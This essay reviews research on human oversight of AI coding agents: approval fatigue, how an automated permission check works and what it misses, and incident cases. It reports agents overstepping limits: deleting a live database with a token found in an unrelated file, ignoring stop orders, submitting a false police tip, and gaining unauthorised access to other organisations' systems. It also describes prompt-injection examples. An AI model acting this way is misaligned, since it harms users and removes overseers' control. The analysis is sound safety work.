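Planting an error can test how well a person supervises a single agent. Anthropic has planted one in the approval prompts of more than a thousand people. The agent waits for an answer, so its speed can't explain why someone approves a harmful action.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded how the tester responded. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the answer.

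Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions before they run, and it blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to work out how far the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
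| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring permission from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were no better at the cases the check got wrong. Six refusals are too few to say much about why.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

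### How far to trust the result

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose unsaved work is at risk. They might also have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them. Real users would have to catch dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the check, so the check could still catch more than they do even if the testers' 13.6% is far too low for real users.

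Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since the results appeared in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The company benefits when agents can run for longer without stopping, and it had developed the check itself. The testers might have done better with a different set of commands. The announcement doesn't give the number of safe commands they refused. Users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, so some of the 143 refusals may have been unrelated to the danger.

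Anthropic found a similar pattern in real projects when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate for manual approval even if they read every prompt.

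### Prompts in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show whether people missed bad commands. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a plan gives a person much more to disagree with. Somebody may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different design, but they would find little to dislike in a command that lists the files in a folder.

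The number of users who turn the prompts off is stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of users had used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks skipped. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as the apparent risk and their trust in the agent.

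*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py` and not what the script would do.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems and found that most ask the user about each command or call. A few ask for one decision about a whole plan, which is closer to the level at which Claude Code's users push back.

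### What a better prompt can do

Independent experiments have found higher refusal rates than Anthropic did, and they help distinguish inattention from a lack of information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe, many of them only because of something the agent had done earlier.

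In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request can't tell that it breaks the user's rule.

Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

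| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information led to slower and better decisions. The summary may have led to fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but this is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even when they had every relevant fact on the screen and no agent to keep up with, people approved about a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests.

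The median decision with a full log took 38.6 seconds, enough time for an agent that takes 5 seconds a step to complete seven more actions. A supervisor watching live would therefore be too late to stop this sort of violation, even if they understood the problem as well as the volunteers did. Requiring approval gives the supervisor time to decide because the agent has to wait.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action spent about 8 seconds on each and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people did and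 many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 also let it read private messages.

A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated check had escalated, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. Seeing fewer, more relevant prompts did not make people noticeably more careful, at least over a short session.

People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it in 66.8% of cases. This gives little support to the idea that people are stricter when they write the rules themselves, though the comparison is less reliable than the other two because Yan recruited some of this group separately.

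These refusal rates are probably higher than Anthropic's 13.6% mostly because bad requests were more common. They made up half of the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could contain dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work.

### Errors that nobody points out

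Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The programmers worked at their own pace, with no prompt to tell them when to check the agent's work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

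The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and for 34 of those they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the study doesn't prove that five more minutes of reading would have found the other defects. The programmers who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore wrongly conclude that its most careful reviewers are idle.

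Seeing a test fail made programmers more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failing test, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. In real work, reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback on the defects they miss.

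People do even worse when the agent is deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were sometimes more vulnerable because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Warnings helped most when they interrupted the work and were quick to verify.

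### Why attention fades

Psychologists knew that people are poor at watching for rare events long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long watches missed submarine echoes. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and report the occasional double step. The double steps were easy to see, but people missed more of them after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

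Mackworth's task resembles live monitoring, in which nothing reminds a person to look. Approval prompts remind people to look, but people can learn to answer them without reading. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent requests by habit when the requests looked like familiar boilerplate. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment seems to come more from such habit than from the tiredness of a radar watch, although both could contribute.

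Over-trust is a third problem. Operators check an automated system less after it has worked well for a while, which researchers call complacency. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant described checking an AI system's work at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this." Each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile, so a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise. Trust in a reliable system is often correct, and it becomes complacency only when people stop checking in high-stakes situations.

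Ignoring prompts can even be a reasonable way to save time. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends 16.3 seconds on each prompt, the median for the simplest prompt in the invoice study, checking all 1,000 would take about four and a half hours. At that study's error rates, the person would refuse about 83 safe requests and have a 45% chance of refusing the dangerous one. Few employers or users would accept that, which helps explain why Mitchell and colleagues want software to handle the checks that need no human judgement.

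### Monitoring agents in a laboratory

Unlike a dangerous command, a scientific error may not be recognisable to someone who reads it, as Passi and Singh found in fieldwork that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They observed computational biologists testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory analysis.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin, and the team at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

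Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, had a quick test for this. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. A biologist can check this at a glance, even when the agent has written many thousands of words.

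The test doesn't catch everything. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs, and the graph looks plausible. A supervisor could study the graph for an hour and miss the mistake unless they knew to compare individual labels with the video.

The team ran its agents under fixed conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously. The fieldwork therefore can't show how often a live observer would catch such errors, and it covers one laboratory whose members were looking for agents' mistakes. It does show that time and attention may not be enough without the right expertise, and that a well-chosen signal can save a supervisor a lot of reading. So Passi and Singh want products to show people the cues that reveal a failure while they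 can still act on it, rather than a complete record of everything the agent does.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company moved routine decisions from people to a software check. The agent can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without it, on the assumption that the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents go through the check unless a narrow rule already allows them.

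The check has two stages. In the first, a model is told to lean towards blocking and answers with a single token, either block or allow. Allowed actions run immediately. If the model flags an action, it considers the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning delays only a few.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might contain a persuasive excuse, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It checks each action against what the user authorised, and the agent's own decisions don't count as authorisation.

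After a block, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the run ends instead.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger this. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would have to take about 5,000 actions to get 20 false alarms, or about 32 hours of work at the average pace in the *TraceLab* logs. An agent that reaches the limit has more likely been trying actions that should be blocked, or has kept retrying one harmless step that the check wrongly blocks.

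The limit counts only blocked actions, so if the check allows a harmful action, the person gets no signal to look.

### What the check misses

The check's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation in April, using tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was deliberately left vague. Their result is far worse than any of Anthropic's:

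| Test | Harmful actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands in the 1,053-person experiment | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions the check reviewed | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |
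| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

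The first stage alone missed 6.6% of those 52 cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, much as users do when they stop reading prompts.

More than a third of the actions in the ambiguous tasks skipped the check because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a job was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file directly. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their figures and Anthropic's to the workload and don't see a contradiction. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and the 81% describes an older version on unusually hard cases. But vague requests are common in everyday work, and a second opinion is most useful for them.

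In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through hidden instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models with no check, so the result is better evidence that the models resist hijacking than that the check prevents it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation. He agrees that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop, in which a malicious package includes instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before running the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. He would rather run agents where they can't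 reach anything valuable.

### Whether the check preserves human control

Auto mode has spread quickly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default mode on every plan. Whether this is good for human control depends partly on how much control the prompts gave people before.

The argument that auto mode preserves human control is that people had little control when they approved commands themselves. A person who approves 86% of dangerous commands has the authority to stop them but rarely uses it. In auto mode, the person still sets the goal and the limits, and the system enforces those limits and returns to the person when the agent gets stuck. An organisation can also prohibit actions outright, even when a user asks for them. The person can still interrupt at any moment, and has more attention left for reviewing plans and finished work, where people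 seem to use their judgement more.

The opposing argument is that the person has lost the decision that matters most. Whether "clean up the PR" includes overwriting shared history depends on what the user meant, but a model now decides. If it misreads the request and allows the action, the user gets no notice and can't correct the mistake before the harm is done. The same company makes the agent and the check, so both may miss the same problems. People who no longer see individual actions will also know less about the work when the agent hands control back, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. After following the assistant for only a few minutes, Yan's second group still approved almost half of the excessive actions that an automated check had referred to them.

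Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of control. The check replaces control over individual actions, which users who had stopped reading the prompts mostly had in name only. The careful minority do lose something, and Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. People keep control over goals and limits only if they state them precisely enough for the check to enforce, and the check's most common mistake suggests they often don't. A sensible compromise would be to ask the person whenever the check detects a serious danger and is relying on vague consent. These prompts would be rare, and each could state the consequence plainly, as in the invoice study.

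### The same errors at different paces

These experiments show that people miss many errors even with unlimited time, but they don't measure how many more people would miss if the agent kept acting while they checked its work. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the same errors at different speeds.

Recorded runs make this practical. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised OpenAI's Operator agent by watching a video of it at work. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement. Researchers could plant one harmful action in a recording like this and randomly assign people to watch it at 2, 8 or 30 seconds per action. A fourth group would get a prompt to approve each action, with no time limit. A small separate group, told in advance that the recording contained an error, would show whether people can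 recognise the harmful action at all.

The error would have to be rare, since people who expect an error in every second request behave differently. The 60 actions take two minutes at the fastest pace and half an hour at the slowest, so the researchers would need a second version that keeps the total time equal, to distinguish the effect of pace from that of a long, dull session. They should also count how often people stop harmless actions, because someone who stops everything will catch every error.

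If each person is shown one error, about 240 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 14% to 24% in the share who catch it. The four main groups would need about 960 people in total, fewer than Anthropic recruited. If speed is the main limit, more people should catch the error as the pace slows, with the share approaching that of the group with no time limit. If attention is the main limit, people should do nearly as badly at 30 seconds per action as at 8, and might do worse as their minds wander.

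## How quickly agents' mistakes become irreversible

A bad action that a person misses does lasting harm only if nobody can undo it in time. Anthropic classified about 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible, but individual incidents better show how an accident unfolds and when a person could have stepped in. At PocketOS, a small software company, one action did all the damage at once. A Meta researcher's agent deleted email in a series of actions that the researcher tried to stop. In several of Anthropic's tests, nobody noticed what an agent had done until weeks or months after it finished.

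A rough calculation shows when a slower agent would help. If the intervention window is made up of the agent's own steps, doubling the step time doubles the window. To give the supervisor enough time, the agent would have to be slower by a factor of

slowdown needed = supervisor's response time ÷ intervention window

A supervisor who needs 14 seconds but has a 7-second window would need the agent to work at half its speed. This calculation doesn't apply when something other than the agent's pace determines the length of the window, as in the PocketOS case.

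### One request at PocketOS

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

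The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) when its login details didn't match. It looked for another way in and found an API token (a key that lets software act on an account) in a file unrelated to the job. It then used the token to tell Railway, which hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. That volume contained the live data and the backups.

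Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's account confirms the command and the immediate deletion but gives no duration. Nobody could have used those nine seconds to intervene, because the agent had already sent the request. Cancelling the command on PocketOS's side would probably have changed nothing once Railway had started to carry it out.

A supervisor could realistically have stopped the deletion only by stepping in earlier, when the agent was looking for a token. Crane doesn't say how long before the deletion this happened. If the gap was one 5-second step, a supervisor who needs 14 seconds would have been in time only if the agent had been nearly three times slower. The supervisor would also have had to notice the problem, and coding agents often read files that contain keys. The word `volumeDelete` in the command was a clear warning, but the command identified the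 volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held live data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may not be why it issued the command, but a hurried person who saw the same command in an approval prompt could easily have made the same guess.

### What PocketOS got back

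Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. By then the only remedy was to recover the data, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

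On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the repair took 30 minutes once they had made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday, perhaps because of time zones. The data therefore seemed lost for about two days, although restoring it took half an hour.

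Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate backups in another location in case of a disaster, and that the old route the agent used had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. So the deletion was reversible all along, but the person who needed to reverse it didn't know that. The rental companies could not recover their lost Saturday, even though the data came back.

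Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and customers could undo them during that time. Requests sent by software skipped the delay, but Railway has since extended it to them, a change Abdelwahab sums up as "make the destructive thing slow". Under the new rule, Crane's ten minutes would have used about 0.35% of the 48 hours. An agent working at a third of the speed would have given a supervisor about ten more seconds before the deletion, whereas the delay gives two days without slowing the agent.

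Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. With a narrower token, the agent's mistake would have been harmless however fast the agent acted.

Delays like Railway's work well for deletions because the host still has the data during the delay. They are less useful for actions that other people need to see immediately. A product can hold an email for a minute before sending it, but nobody can reliably make a password secret again after it has been public for an hour.

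### The shutdown that a check blocked

A similar accident almost happened inside Anthropic. In a long session, Claude tried to stop the processes on roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Anthropic says the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

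Without the check, how much a person could have saved depends on how the commands would have run. If they had stopped one pod per second, stopping them all would have taken 33 minutes, and a supervisor who responded in 14 seconds would have lost 14 pods. If they had stopped all the pods in parallel, the supervisor might have lost everything. The agent's step time would have been the same either way. Training jobs usually save their progress at intervals, so some of the work might have survived, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the loss.

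Anthropic describes two other actions that the check blocked. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Publishing the report could have become irreversible as soon as a stranger copied it. The excessive access would have done no harm until somebody misused it, so a person could have revoked it hours later.

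A slower agent wouldn't have improved any of these outcomes, because the check acted before there was anything to undo. But Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, and they don't show how often the check lets similar commands through.

### Three minutes in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw to sort email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then switched it to a real inbox and told it to suggest what to delete or archive, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

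The real inbox was much larger. Its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of earlier steps to fit in the model's context. Compaction removed Yue's instruction, which had worked like an approval prompt but existed only as text in the context. No software enforced it.

A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes gives the times of Yue's messages, rounded to the minute:

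| Time | What Yue wrote |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | Asked what was going on and what the agent was doing |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept going throughout. One of its commands included a note about deleting everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, and another included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her message telling the agent that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host".

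Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act within about a minute, but stopping the agent took at least two more. Stopping the agent is the last part of the intervention test, and a working stop button reduces it to about a second. Ending the processes on the computer stopped the loop, while Yue's messages only added text for the model to process.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. A slower agent would have deleted fewer. If each command trashed 20 emails, an agent issuing one command every 5 seconds would have trashed 480 in the two minutes after the first order to stop, compared with 80 at one command every 30 seconds. Slowing the agent would not help if a single command emptied the whole inbox, and the agent seems to have been moving towards broader commands.

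The emails may have been recoverable. Archived messages stay in the account, and Gmail, which the agent was using, normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days. Yue still needed to reach the computer quickly, partly because it wasn't clear what the agent would do next.

Crane cites a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted that the feature meant to restrict the agent had a critical bug. Like Yue, the user was watching and reacted, so faster reactions would not have solved the problem.

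### Errors nobody was watching for

Accidents that somebody saw as they happened get most of the attention, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less visible ones on 9 October 2026. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal.

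The best-documented case is a false police tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model filled in the tip form as though it were a witness who had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer.

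The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

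Anyone watching could have caught this mistake, but the run was automated. The tip is about 30 words long, takes 8 seconds to read, and is obviously inappropriate for a test. With an 8-second window and an 81-day response, the formula gives a slowdown factor of about 875,000, so no realistic change in the agent's speed would have helped. The site's spam filter did help, and a rule against submitting forms on real websites would have helped too.

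Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting. Anthropic has not named the organisations involved, but Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies the forms as 20 incomplete visa applications. Agents sent them to the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load, according to Cross.

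A more serious case went unnoticed for longer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it didn't cover some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August, about seven months later.

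The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending one minute on each of these would have needed about 77 working years. The search found no other incidents as severe as the four, but this doesn't rule out less severe ones like the police tip.

Slower agents would produce fewer transcripts, so speed has some effect on how soon people find a problem like this. But even at half speed, all of Anthropic's agents together would still have produced millions of flagged transcripts to review. The company responded to the October cases by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

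### Slowing the right actions

| Incident | When people noticed | What stopped the harm | Would a slower agent have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Within 10 minutes | Nothing; the host restored the data about two days later | Only if somebody had been watching and understood the command |
| Shutdown inside Anthropic | Before it ran | An automated check | No |
| Yue's inbox | By 6:00 pm | Ending the processes, some time after 6:03 pm | Yes, unless one command deleted everything |
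| False police tip | 81 days later | A spam filter | No |
| Security test in January | About seven months later | Not reported | No |

Slowing every step also delays the whole task to give a supervisor only a few more seconds. At 5 seconds a step, 125 actions take a little over ten minutes, and about one of them is irreversible if Anthropic's 0.8% applies. Making every step three times as long adds nearly 21 minutes and gives the supervisor 15 seconds to stop the irreversible action. Pausing for a minute before that action alone adds only one minute and gives the supervisor four times as long. Software should be able to recognise a command called `volumeDelete` easily, but a plausible entry in a web form is harder to recognise.

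The incidents also suggest checking an agent when a step fails. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. The same pattern appears in other incidents. The PocketOS agent's login details didn't match, the upload inside Anthropic failed, and the practice visa site, if Cross is right, didn't load. Each of these obstacles came at least one step before the harmful action, so products could pause an agent that responds to a failed step by looking for new credentials or a new destination. No published test shows how many harmless workarounds such a rule would interrupt.

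### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

These cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. People learned about PocketOS because its founder wrote an angry post that received more than 6.8 million views, and about the inbox because Yue told the story well. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a better story than a report that is slightly wrong for a year, so fast, visible accidents are probably overrepresented in the news. That may be one reason people think of speed as the main danger.

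Accidents that somebody prevented rarely become news, so the coverage can't show how often live monitoring works either.

Unnoticed harm is even harder to count. Anthropic found the January incident and the police tip only because it searched its own records, and it published the results, so a company that never searches will appear to have a cleaner record. Anthropic's cases also come mostly from tests, some of which deliberately left out the safeguards in its released products, so the cases may not resemble what happens to customers.

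The people who supplied these details also had a stake in how the incident was seen. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Railway needed to reassure its customers. Their accounts are more convincing where they agree, as they do on the command, the immediate deletion and the eventual recovery.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged depends less on publicity. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a change to a local file that anyone could reverse, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. But the scale combines the size of a harm with whether it can be undone, and the published results don't include any times. The sample also covers only account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

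### What an incident record would need to contain

Public databases currently leave out most of what the intervention test requires. The OECD monitors AI incidents and publishes short AI-generated summaries of them. Its summary of the inbox case mentions repeated attempts to stop the agent but gives no times. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a "30-hour outage" and significant data loss. But Crane's 30-hour figure was how long Crane had gone without an answer about recovery, and customers were already working from the old backup by then. The summary also doesn't mention that Railway restored the data.

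A record that could settle whether speed was to blame would include:

- the time, to the second, of the first wrong action, the first sign that a person could have seen, the moment somebody noticed, the first attempt to stop the agent and the actual stop;
- every action in between, with each operation in a batch or script counted separately;
- whether anyone was watching, what the product showed them and whether they approved the action;
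- when the harm became permanent, with a correction if somebody later reversed it;
- how the problem came to light, since a routine search finds different cases from a customer's complaint.

With these times, researchers could work out whether the person would have stopped the agent if it had acted more slowly. They would also need a more representative sample than news reports provide, such as sessions drawn at random from a company's logs, including those in which people stopped the agent in time.

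Session logs already contain many of these times. The hardest to recover is when a person noticed the problem, though a question like Yue's at 6:00 pm shows that they had noticed by then. Cross reports that after the October disclosures, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately. These disclosures would show how long anyone had to prevent the harm if they included times, rather than only describing what went wrong, as the OECD's summaries do.

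## What trading and recommender systems show about machine speed

Financial regulators have timed records of incidents, which are missing for AI agents. They have used trading data to reconstruct two well-known stock market accidents, one of them second by second. In both, software acted far too fast for anyone to follow each decision, but people's choices still affected how much damage it did.

### Orders in microseconds

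High-frequency traders use software that reads an exchange's price data and responds with orders within microseconds (millionths of a second). At Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives exchange, the equipment makes it impossible to respond in less than about 2.79 microseconds, and around ten firms respond in less than 2.83 microseconds in the most active products (Deutsche Börse, *Insights into Trading System Dynamics*, 2025). A person who needs 550 milliseconds to choose between two buttons takes nearly 200,000 times as long.

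Some firms start sending an order before they have received all the data they need to decide whether they want it. Eurex now provides an address to which they can redirect an unwanted order while still sending it, so that it never reaches the trading system.

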